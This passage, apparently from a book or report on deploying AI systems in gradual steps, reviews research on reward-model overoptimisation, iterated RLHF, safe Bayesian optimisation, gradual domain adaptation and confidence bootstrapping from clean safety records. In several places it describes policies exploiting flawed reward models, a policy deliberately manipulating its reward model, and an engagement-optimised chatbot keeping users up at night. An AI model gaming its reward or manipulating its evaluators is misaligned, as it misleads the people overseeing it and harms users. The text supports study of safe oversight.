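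Larger samples reduce these errors. If judged replies get numerical scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer fits the curve to measurements at d = 1, 2 and 3, predicting the peak to within a fifth with 95% confidence would take about 5,400 scored replies at each rung. With rungs at d = 2, 4 and 6, about 250 at each would be enough. The peak becomes easy to predict once the rungs extend much of the way to it, but by then the warning is less useful.

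All of this assumes the developer has the right formula. The table compares the best-of-n curve with a reinforcement-learning curve that matches it at d = 1 and d = 3.

| d | d(1 − 0.05d) | d(0.95 − 0.091 log d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 7.40 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 13.55 |

The second curve peaks only after d exceeds 12,000. At d = 2 the two curves differ by less than 0.03, and detecting that difference would take nearly 6,000 scored replies even if the other two measurements were perfect.

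Developers usually know which optimisation method they are using, which helps them choose a formula but does not always determine it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The logarithmic curve and a quadratic in d both fitted their results well, with similar error.

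Forecasting did work over a short distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted new results with n up to 60,000, which extended d from about 2.4 to 3.2. They advise caution about extrapolating further because a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could break the pattern, and none of their policies was capable enough to try.

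#### What retraining should do to the curve

The same paper predicts what happens when developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each. If every round starts a new curve with the same a and b, and the distances add up, the total reward is

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a reward of 3.7. Four rounds peak at four times the distance, d = 29.6, with four times the reward. On this account, there is no natural limit to how far the operators can go, because they can always add another round.

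Gao and colleagues do not believe it could continue forever. They expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, and had not tested whether a and b stay constant. The extra term also does not reduce the loss to noise that a captures. Their prediction is best read as the optimistic case, in which every new reward model is as accurate near its own training data as the first one was.

### Four rounds with a judge that never errs

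Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the retraining loop for several rounds and measured the result. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judgments to define the true reward.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions. The large model picked the better reply, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the picks. They then optimised the policy for 6,000 training steps, testing it every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds of each method and used eight random seeds for nearly every experiment, though one configuration had four.

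With the best method, the learned reward moved closer to the gold reward in every round. The policies also earned more gold reward for a given KL divergence, but most methods improved little after the third round. All methods still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores under the learned and gold rewards, which showed a remaining discrepancy that the averages had partly hidden. In every round, this discrepancy grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it grew fastest in the first round.

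#### Keeping the old feedback

The researchers compared three ways of using feedback from different rounds: training each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but it makes each round of reward-model training take longer than the last.

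Much of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data, since a mixed sample of 1,000 comparisons was only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Yet even the reward models trained on the newest 1,000 avoided the worst failure of the first round, when the policy's gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. The gold reward of the later policies stayed positive. The first-round and later reward models were trained on the same number of comparisons, but the later comparisons included replies from an optimised policy. This agrees with the controlled test at Anthropic, which used human judges.

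Combining the reward models worked less well than pooling the data. Averaging the scores of all the models so far, or averaging their weights, did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores came close to pooling the data by the fourth round, as did giving each reply the lowest score any model assigned it.

The first round may also have been an easy baseline to beat. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The threshold may differ in other settings, but a first reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons leaves a lot of room for improvement.

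#### Starting again or carrying on

The rounds also differed in their starting policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, an early mistake could ruin the later rounds. In these runs the policy overoptimised in the first and second rounds, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The reward model had improved by then, but long optimisation had narrowed the range of replies the policy produced, so training had few alternatives to reinforce.

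Restarting every round from the original policy avoided this problem and was the most reliable choice. The restarted policy benefits from all the feedback without keeping the behaviour the previous policy learned. However, each round must repeat the optimisation from the beginning, which limits how far the method can optimise the policy. A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the earlier starting point and the trained policy. This improved results steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

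This is a form of path dependence, in which two ladders with the same feedback rules can end differently because of something that happened on an early rung. An operator may therefore want to keep the original policy and all the feedback, and treat each rung's policy as disposable. Even with a good reward model at rung k, training may not be able to repair the policy that arrives there.

Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, but the most successful runs here restarted, so the results do not directly refute it. However, the runs that continued fared worst, which is hard to reconcile with each round adding the same improvement.

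#### How far the result carries

Wolf and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that comparisons of the latest policy's outputs make the reward model harder to exploit when the judge is consistent and correct. It offers much less support for relying on a long series of gradually larger deployments, partly because the gold model acted as the judge and its verdicts were correct by definition. Any mistake it shared with the reward model would have counted as success, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when human judges are wrong.

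The conditions hardly changed either. Every round used short written instructions from the same collection, and no policy gained new permissions or worked on longer tasks. The reward model got better at judging replies from more heavily optimised policies, and the degree of optimisation is one way rungs can differ. For the budget assistant, this is like comparing 100 plans instead of 10 for the same households. The experiments include nothing like the step from a household to a city.

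### Errors that survive retraining

Retraining can also fail to remove an error that is plainly visible in the policy's outputs. The policy produces the data on which developers retrain the reward model, but ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that the policy can then exploit a weakness in the reward model, and that the resulting feedback can reinforce the weakness.

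Suppose the budget assistant's reward model can only score a plan by multiplying the family's monthly savings by a single weight. The family is happiest saving €500 a month, which it values at 5 points. It values saving €100 at 1 point, €800 at 2 and €900 at 1. In each round, the operators ask the family to compare the current plan with the original one, which saves €100.

At €500, the family prefers the current plan to the original, so retraining gives savings a positive weight and the assistant raises them. At €800, the family still prefers the current plan to the original, so the weight stays positive and the assistant raises savings again. The reward model predicts the family's answer correctly each time, yet every increase after €500 leaves the family worse off. The increases stop near €900, where the plan is no better than the original.

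In this example, asking the family to compare €800 with €700 would expose the error. The comparisons that Gauthier and colleagues analyze have the same structure as the harmful version, with one reply from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference. A gate built on such comparisons checks whether the system is still better than the original, so it can pass a system that is worse than it was three steps ago.

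The paper tests the idea in a simulation where the true reward has a single sharp peak. The reward model is a small neural network that learns from the latest 50 samples, and each of the 4,000 rounds adds five new ones. The standard policy first moves towards the peak and then drifts away. In further tests, this collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger models often helped substantially. This fits the savings example, where a model able to represent a peak could have learned one from the earlier rounds' answers.

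When the policy chooses among replies, the proposed remedy penalises any reply whose score has just fallen in retraining, because the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be. The researchers tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another AI model to compare answers to 817 questions. The new method's answers won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with direct access to the simulated judge's preferences won 440 and lost 256, but developers do not have such access to people's true preferences.

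Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model experiment is small, and that their mathematics assumes a reward model with a unique best fit to any dataset, which most large neural networks lack. So the paper shows that retraining can preserve an error, but not how often this happens in practice. Its results are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose best method kept all the old feedback and restarted the policy each time.

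There is also no general guarantee that the rounds of retraining will converge. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and retraining on that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees quick convergence to a stable model if, among other things, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Optimisation often violates this condition. If two budgets score 5.01 and 5.00, a tiny correction to the reward model can reverse their order and move every family from one budget to the other. Even a stable reward model is only the best fit to its own policy's outputs, and it may be badly wrong about plans that the policy never proposes.

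### What additional feedback buys

Recent work on the amount of feedback gives one possible reason for the flattening after three rounds. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised problem in which the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. They prove that the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

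σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. When feedback is the limiting factor, the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of M. Doubling the improvement then means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, from a thousand to about a trillion.

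Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the best achievable reward very closely. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. If the square-root law applied to Wolf and colleagues' pooled data, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons would add about 5% to the achievable improvement, and from 3,000 to 4,000 would add less than 2%.

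However, the theorem may not apply when the reward model is retrained at every step. It assumes that the pairs for comparison are selected without any knowledge of their quality, but in iterated training they come from policies that earlier feedback has already improved. Well-chosen questions can also be far more informative than arbitrary ones, as Amin and colleagues' results on an agent that selects its own tasks illustrate. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work, so there is not yet a comparable law for how much each additional step contributes.

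The longest record of the loop with real users comes from Meta, whose apps let people talk to AI characters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of the underlying model, seven of them from before the public launch in July 2024. They compared each of the next eight with a baseline for a week, using randomly selected groups of users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The rate at which the model violated its characters' instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

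The team took precautions against overoptimisation. Before training the reward model, they filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that it would not learn to reward these features. They also evaluated new chat models with a second reward model that was not used in the reinforcement learning. This work is good evidence from outside simulations that a developer can repeat the loop many times and usually improve the quantity it measures.

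That quantity was engagement, which can differ from what users truly prefer. Nie and colleagues selected training data partly by whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Someone who stays up until three in the morning talking to a character sends that signal all night, even if they regret it the next day.

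## How large the next step may be

Retraining corrects a preference model in situations where people have already judged its results. The next step goes beyond those situations, so operators need another reason to think it is safe. Passing earlier tests is not enough by itself, because a model can pass all of them and still fail disastrously at the next step. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which a learner tries to improve a system without ever choosing an unsafe action. According to the paper, the learner cannot do this without some assumption about how reward and safety vary, and its analysis assumes that both vary smoothly.

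The simplest assumption of this kind is a Lipschitz bound, which is a speed limit on change. Suppose that moving one percentage point of a parks budget can change residents' rating of the parks by at most 4 points. Moving three percentage points can then change it by at most 12. In symbols,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between two conditions and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope that the assumption allows. The limit has to hold everywhere, including where nobody has looked. If it does, a single test covers the surrounding area too. When the true value at a tested point is v and harm begins below 0, everything within a distance of v/L is harmless.

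### A doubling ladder and a careful one

Let x measure how far a system pushes its plans beyond familiar conditions. The preference model's learned reward is x, so pushing further always scores higher. The true value is also x up to 8, but it falls by 3 for each unit beyond that, and people come to harm when it drops below 0. For simplicity, assume that people can measure the true value exactly wherever operators deploy the system.

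A doubling ladder has rungs at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The model's prediction is exactly right at the first four rungs, so retraining changes nothing and the system passes the gate each time. At 16, the true value is 8 − 3 × 8 = −16.

Suppose a tester knows the slope never exceeds 3. Below the peak, a value of x permits a step of x/3, so the tester may multiply x by 4/3 with each step.

| Step | x | True value | Safe distance beyond x |
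|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 7.49 | 7.49 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 9.99 | 2.03 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 10.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The eighth step passes the peak and lands at 9.99. The model predicted a value of 9.99 there, but people report about 2, so the tester discovers the error without anyone being harmed. The remaining value permits one last step, to 10.67. A sensible tester would instead turn back at the eighth step and look for the peak between 7.49 and 9.99, since the slope limit guarantees that this whole range is safe.

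The doubling ladder follows the same rule with an assumed slope of 1, since a value of x then permits a step of x. All four of its passes support that assumption, because the slope between any two of the tested points is exactly 1. With an assumed slope of 2, the tester multiplies x by 1.5, passes the test at 7.59 and then reaches 11.39, where the true value is −2.17. With 2.5, the first step past the peak reaches 10.54, which is still just safe, and the next step does slight harm. Overestimating the slope slows the tester down instead. A tester who assumes 3 gets past the peak in eight steps, while one who assumes 30 needs 64.

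The size of the permitted step depends on the latest value and the slope limit L, not on the number of earlier passes. If feedback can be wrong by up to E, the tester must subtract E from the measured value before dividing by L. Repeating the test can then recover only some of the distance lost to random error. A long record of passes may still support confidence in continued operation under the same conditions.

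### SafeOpt, step by step

In practice people's feedback is noisy, and operators want a setting that is good as well as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for finding such a setting despite the noise, and tested it on film recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation, a treatment in which a bad setting can hurt the patient.

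Suppose the parks department on rung 3 of the budget assistant's ladder lets the assistant move money from maintenance to new planting. Residents rate the parks from 0 to 100, the department counts a rating below 40 as harm, and it trusts the limit of 4 points for each percentage point moved. SafeOpt then works as follows:

1. Start from a safe seed, which is a setting that the operators already know to be harmless. The department moved 5% last year without trouble.
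2. Estimate the rating at every setting, with a lower and an upper confidence bound. SafeOpt does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The bounds lie β standard deviations below and above the estimate. At 5%, say, the estimate is 70 and the bounds are 64 and 76.
3. Expand the safe set, using the lower bound. A rating of 64 is 24 points above the threshold, and 24/4 = 6, so every shift up to 11% is safe.
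4. Choose the next test from within the safe set. A setting qualifies if it might be the best one, or if a good result there would make the safe set larger. Among the settings that qualify, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds. Here that might be 11%.
5. Collect feedback, update the model and repeat. If residents rate the parks at 58 ± 6 when the department moves 11%, the safe set grows to 14%. If the result at 14% is 46 ± 6, the lower bound is exactly 40 and the safe set stays as it is. More ratings might narrow the range to 46 ± 2, which extends the set to 15%.
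6. Stop when no safe test could add another setting and the best value is precise enough, or when the testing budget runs out.

If the confidence bounds and the slope limit both hold, SafeOpt never tests a harmful setting, with a probability that the operators choose in advance. It also converges to the best setting in the reachable safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes this set as everything that the operators can infer to be safe from the seed, plus everything they can then infer to be safe from those settings, and so on until there is nothing left to add.

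The best setting overall may lie outside that set. Suppose moving 20% to 30% of the budget leaves the parks shabby, while moving 40% would pay for a complete redesign that residents would love. SafeOpt will never find the redesign. A test that certifies a setting six points away also certifies everything in between, so no test can certify settings beyond a harmful range. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, accept this as a consequence of safety and aim only for the best setting the method can reach. When an improvement lies beyond a harmful range, the operators of a ladder can likewise either give it up or jump to it without a guarantee.

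Berkenkamp and colleagues also extended the method to handle several safety limits at once. A preference ladder would need this, because a budget that most families like can still cause one family to lose its home. They used the extended method to tune the controller of a small flying robot and to apply what they had learned to other flying speeds. This transfer assumes something about how similar two speeds are. Speed has a natural scale for making that comparison, but there is no known equivalent for comparing a household with a city.

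This kind of caution doesn't have to be slower than expert judgement. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* describes a later version that expands the safe set before optimising. The paper reports that, in a clinical comparison with expert physicians, this version explored a larger safe region and found a better stimulation strategy for patients with spinal cord injuries.

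### Shortcuts that void the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if β is large enough. The formula for β requires an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, a number that reflects how large the function is and how sharply it varies. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found no way to derive such a limit from ordinary knowledge of a realistic problem. They also report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4.

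To see whether this matters, they ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with a norm of 10. The last row of the table shows their own new algorithm.

| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
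| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the popular shortcut tested something unsafe. The average across functions is much lower, but that is little reassurance to operators, who go through only one sequence of deployments and can't tell which kind of function they have. Fiedler and colleagues' Real-β-SafeOpt, which uses the correct formula and the correct norm, removed the violations but left nearly a third of the runs unable to start. Doubling the assumed norm for extra safety left more than two thirds unable to start. Operators under pressure to show progress would be tempted to assume a smaller norm.

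LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, takes the statistical model out of the safety decision. It counts a new setting as safe if

y − E − L × distance ≥ threshold

where y is the measured result at a tested setting and E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process now only decides which of the safe settings to try next. A bad statistical model can waste tests, but it can't cause a violation as long as L and E are correct.

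E also affects the gate. If ratings can be off by 3 points, a safe plan with a true rating of 41 can score 38 and set off an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E when such false alarms cause serious problems, and they double it in their own experiments.

A third algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps LoSBO's safety rule and searches the area around each tested point without a grid, so it can handle more dimensions than the original SafeOpt. SafeOpt compares settings on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. The budget assistant's rungs differ in five, and a grid with 100 values for each would have ten billion points.

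LoSBO's clean record matches its proof, but it does not show that anyone could obtain the right slope limit in practice. The experimenters knew each function, so they measured its steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10%. Operators would have to estimate the slope from trials, and as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those trials would already have to be safe. In the doubling example, the trials up to 8 suggest a slope of 1.

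Bottero and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant a difficult tuning parameter and rely on the Gaussian process alone. But their guarantee requires a limit on the function's norm, which Fiedler and colleagues could not find a way to derive. Amani and colleagues also avoid the Lipschitz constant, by assuming that the unknown functions are random draws from a Gaussian process that the learner knows. Each method needs some limit on how the function can change, and the methods differ mainly in how easily an operator can understand and check that limit.

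### Climbing without labels

Because human feedback is expensive, operators may want to move quickly through some deployment steps, observing what happens without asking anyone to judge it. Research on gradual domain adaptation has studied a simple version of this problem. A classifier starts with correctly labelled examples from familiar conditions and must adapt to very different ones, using only unlabelled examples from the conditions in between.

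Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested gradual self-training in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. In this method, the current classifier labels examples from slightly different conditions, a new classifier learns from those labels, and the process repeats. One task was to classify American high-school portraits from 1969 to 1973 by gender, with labels only for portraits from 1905 to 1935. Another was to recognise handwritten digits rotated gradually from nearly upright to about 60 degrees. A third used synthetic data.

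| Method | Synthetic data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Gradual self-training had the highest accuracy on all three tasks. The most informative comparison is with the pooled data, which includes the same intermediate conditions without their order. On the rotated digits, using the order raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points. On the portraits, however, gradual self-training fell well short of the 98% accuracy that the first classifier reached on photographs from its own period.

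#### Why errors can multiply

The theory behind the method also needs a speed limit. Kumar and colleagues assume that between one step and the next, no example moves further than the classifier's margin, which is the distance it tries to keep between the examples and its decision boundary. Let s be the size of the shift as a fraction of that margin. One step then turns a loss of α (on a scale from 0 to 1) into at most

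2α / (1 − s)

plus terms for imperfect fit and limited data. Even with a tiny shift, the loss can double. With s at 0.2 and unlimited data, the bound for a starting loss of 0.1% is 24% after five steps. After seven it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The danger is real, not just a result of a pessimistic proof. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of small shifts in which the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 0.1%, it reaches 50% after 20 steps. Each classifier is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct labels, and adds mistakes of its own. Repeated self-training can increase the loss even when conditions don't change, but only in proportion to the number of steps.

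The paper also gives conditions under which errors do not accumulate. Gradual self-training ends with the best possible classifier if each class follows a bell curve of the same width in every direction, the shifts are small, the first classifier is nearly optimal, and unlabelled data are unlimited. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the experimental results were much better. However, an operator who has only unlabelled data cannot directly tell which case applies.

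#### A better bound and the best path

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error is at most

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where ε₀ is the starting error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between consecutive conditions and n the number of unlabelled examples at each step. They assume that both the classifier and the loss function have a limited slope, so this is a Lipschitz argument too.

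The new bound is compatible with the sequence in which the loss keeps doubling. If each step moves the data by half the margin, the bound can grow by 0.5 or more per step, so after two steps it guarantees nothing, like the older bound. It improves on the older bound when the steps are much shorter than the margin.

The term TΔ is the length of the path from the familiar conditions to the target. Dividing the same path into more steps doesn't change its length, but it adds rounds of labelling error, the T/√n term. More steps also bring in more data, which reduces the last term. The bound therefore implies a best number of steps. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in experiments on four datasets that the error at the target first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps.

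The bound is also lowest when the steps follow the shortest path between the two ends. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, add that the steps should be evenly spaced, and use this to generate artificial intermediate data where real data are scarce.

Changing the mix of cases gradually can fail if every new case is far from those the model handles well. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, each step replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Every new digit was far from anything the classifier could label correctly, and accuracy at the target was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate steps. A company takes the same kind of path if it moves its budget assistant from households to cities by making cities 5% of its customers, then 10%, because the first city differs from the households as much as the last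 one does.

### What fresh labels change

A deployment ladder collects human judgements at every rung, which makes a long ladder less dangerous because it can keep errors from passing upwards. When people judge the budgets at rung 3, their verdicts replace the model's guesses, so a mistake from rung 2 survives only if the new feedback fails to expose it. *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) studies this easier setting, with correct labels at every step, and still finds that there is a best number of steps, so adding rungs doesn't always help.

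Labels also change which path is best, because a detour that would only add distance without them can expose preferences that the direct route would never reveal. This is why the studies of inverse reinforcement learning favoured environments that differ substantially from one another. Adding cities to the customer list 5% at a time also makes more sense if people judge the results, because the first few cities, which bear the risk, then provide correct labels for the later ones.

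These advantages depend on the human judgements being independent of the model. Suppose officials can't follow a ten-year budget but approve it anyway because the assistant's earlier proposals turned out well. Their approval then adds little information to the model's own score. Each step still has human labels, but the process works more like gradual self-training, and errors can accumulate in the same way.

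Operators who skip 99 rungs get no fresh labels over that distance. They also can't use gradual self-training, which uses observations of the intermediate conditions. They have only the value at the last tested rung and whatever slope limit they can defend. In the worked example, the pass at 7.49 covers only up to 9.99, regardless of how many passes came before it.

### Where a speed limit for preferences could come from

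An engineer can often use physics to set a slope limit for a machine, because motors have a maximum torque and tanks take time to fill. An equivalent basis for human preferences is harder to find.

Consequences often change abruptly at a threshold, even if people's preferences usually change smoothly with quantities. A family that likes saving €300 a month will probably feel much the same about €301, but if its account is €1 short, the bank may return the rent payment and the family may lose its home. Similarly, a bridge can carry slightly more weight every year until it fails. No Lipschitz constant can bound a true jump, because the slope there is infinite. A decisive step, after which people can no longer correct the result, may be such a jump.

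Fiedler and colleagues note that their proof also works if the known limit is a curve rather than a straight line, as long as it starts at zero and grows continuously with distance. The proof would still fail if there were a true jump.

Permissions can provide part of a limit. On rung 2 the budget assistant may move up to €200 without asking, so a single wrong payment costs a family at most €200 directly. The indirect cost can be much higher, for example if the assistant cancels a €20 insurance payment a week before a fire. Operators could keep insurance and rent outside the assistant's control. This reduces the slope by design, which is more reliable than estimating it. However, the higher rungs exist partly to test wider permissions, so the protection weakens as the system climbs.

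Operators also have to measure a step by how much it changes the plans the system carries out, not its settings. A tiny correction to the reward model can switch every family to a different budget, even if preferences are perfectly smooth.

For one kind of step, a limit follows from arithmetic. Suppose that the true value of every outcome lies within a range W. If a new policy changes what happens in a share s of cases, the average true value can fall by at most s × W. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects this to KL divergence, the measure of how far training has moved a policy: s is at most the square root of half the divergence. If the tested policy's average is v above the threshold for harm, the next policy's average stays above it as long as its KL divergence from the tested policy is at most

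2 (v/W)²

If v is 0.3 and W is 1, the next policy may be up to 0.18 away. The operators can then collect new feedback, measure v again and take another step.

With this bound, an operator can justify a step size without assuming anything about the shape of people's preferences. But it protects only the average, so a few people may still be seriously harmed. It also applies only when the system optimises harder in the same situations. Moving from household budgets to city budgets, which have no outcomes in common, changes every case at once, so the bound doesn't allow that step unless v is as large as W.

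The operators also need to know W, and so how bad the worst outcome could be. Watching people's choices may not reveal this. The homeowner who declined flood insurance would have declined it whether a flood was worth −50 or +49. If the worst outcome is a thousand times worse than the operators assumed, the permitted divergence shrinks by a factor of about a million, from 0.18 to roughly 0.0000002, and the system can hardly change between tests.

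## How much confidence a clean record earns

A slope limit sets how far the next step may go. A long run of passes helps estimate how much longer a system that has done no harm is likely to go on doing none. Engineers have studied this most thoroughly for self-driving vehicles, which companies deploy in small numbers at first and then in larger ones. They use "demand" for one occasion on which the system could fail, such as a mile or a trip, and "mishap" for the kind of failure they want to rule out. For the budget assistant, a demand could be one household managed for one month, and a mishap could be a household losing money that it can't get back.

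### Why counting miles is not enough

The obvious way to show that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers is to drive them until the record is long enough. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A vehicle exactly that dangerous has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a company needs a death-free record that long to show this at the usual 95% confidence level.

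Engineers call a reliability requirement ultra-high when a system could fall short of it and still pass any feasible test. Civil aviation rules set such a requirement, limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. For design faults, Western regulators accept evidence of careful development practices instead of requiring a statistical demonstration of reliability.

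How long a clean record must be depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an assessor who is already 90% sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. This assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million, because the record has to raise the odds from 1:9 to 19:1 rather than from 9:1 to 19:1.

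### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) try to establish the probability that no mishap will happen during a limited amount of future operation, a more modest goal than establishing a rate of mishaps. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, a clean record raises that confidence, and the higher confidence justifies more operation. They call this confidence bootstrapping.

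Let P be the prior probability that the system contains no fault that could cause a mishap. Rushby, in *Logic and Epistemology*, calls this property perfection, though it covers only critical faults. A fault-free system survives any number of demands. A faulty one that has probability q of a mishap on each demand survives T demands with probability (1 − q)^T, which can be called s. After T clean demands, the probability that the system will also survive the next kT demands is

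C = (P + (1 − P) s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) s)

The numerator is the probability of surviving both periods, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the first.

Nobody knows s. Standard Bayesian inference would require a full probability distribution for q, and an assessor who picks a mathematically convenient one may choose one that is too optimistic without noticing. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only what the evidence supports, which here is P, and fills in the rest of the prior in whatever way makes C lowest. In this case the worst distribution puts all its weight on a single value of q.

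Suppose P is 0.82 and the system has handled 1,000 demands without a mishap. The table shows how confident we can be that it will handle the next 1,000 without one, under different assumptions about the fault.

| If faulty, it fails once in | Chance that such a system had a clean record | Confidence in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 demands | 37% | 95.3% |
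| 1,340 demands | 47% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 demands | 90% | 98.4% |
| 100,000 demands | 99% | 99.8% |

A serious fault would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very mild one will probably stay hidden for another thousand demands. The most dangerous fault is one that causes about one failure in as many demands as the record contains. Even then, confidence is 95%, so an assessor who trusts the figure of 0.82 doesn't need to know anything else about the fault.

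### The confidence horizon

The amount of future operation that a clean record supports at a chosen level of confidence is the confidence horizon. For a given P, it is a fixed multiple k of the past record. These are some of the priors that Bishop and colleagues calculate for 95% confidence:

| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | Prior probability of no faults needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.071 |
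| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

If the budget assistant has managed 500 households for a year without a mishap, its clean record covers 6,000 household-months. With a prior of 0.92, the horizon is 30,000 household-months, which is five more years for the same households or one month for 30,000 similar ones. Growth uses up the horizon faster. If the operators add households at a constant rate, the horizon in calendar time drops from 5 times the past to √6 − 1 (about 1.45) times. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer has a horizon of 7.2 years after five years of steady growth, and immediately doubling the production rate cuts that to 5.8 years.

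The first and last rows of the table show that a clean record is strong evidence about the near future but weak evidence about the distant future. To cover another 4% of the operation already completed, an assessor can start out 93% sure that the system has a fault, but to cover a hundred times the past operation, the assessor must start out about 95% sure that it has none. Over a very long future, even a mild fault will eventually cause a mishap, though it would have left the past record clean. The worst-case value of s therefore approaches 1, and the assessor can no longer use the record to distinguish good systems from bad ones. C then falls to P, so confidence about the distant future comes almost entirely from what the assessor believed before testing.

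Bootstrapping is a good way to pace a rollout, but it does little to justify a sudden large step. Operators therefore have reason to put more effort into the prior as the steps get larger.

### Ten rungs at 95%

Suppose a model is deployed in ten steps and has a 95% chance of passing each one if it has passed all the earlier ones. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% sure that it will pass all ten, operators would need to be about 99.5% sure at each step.

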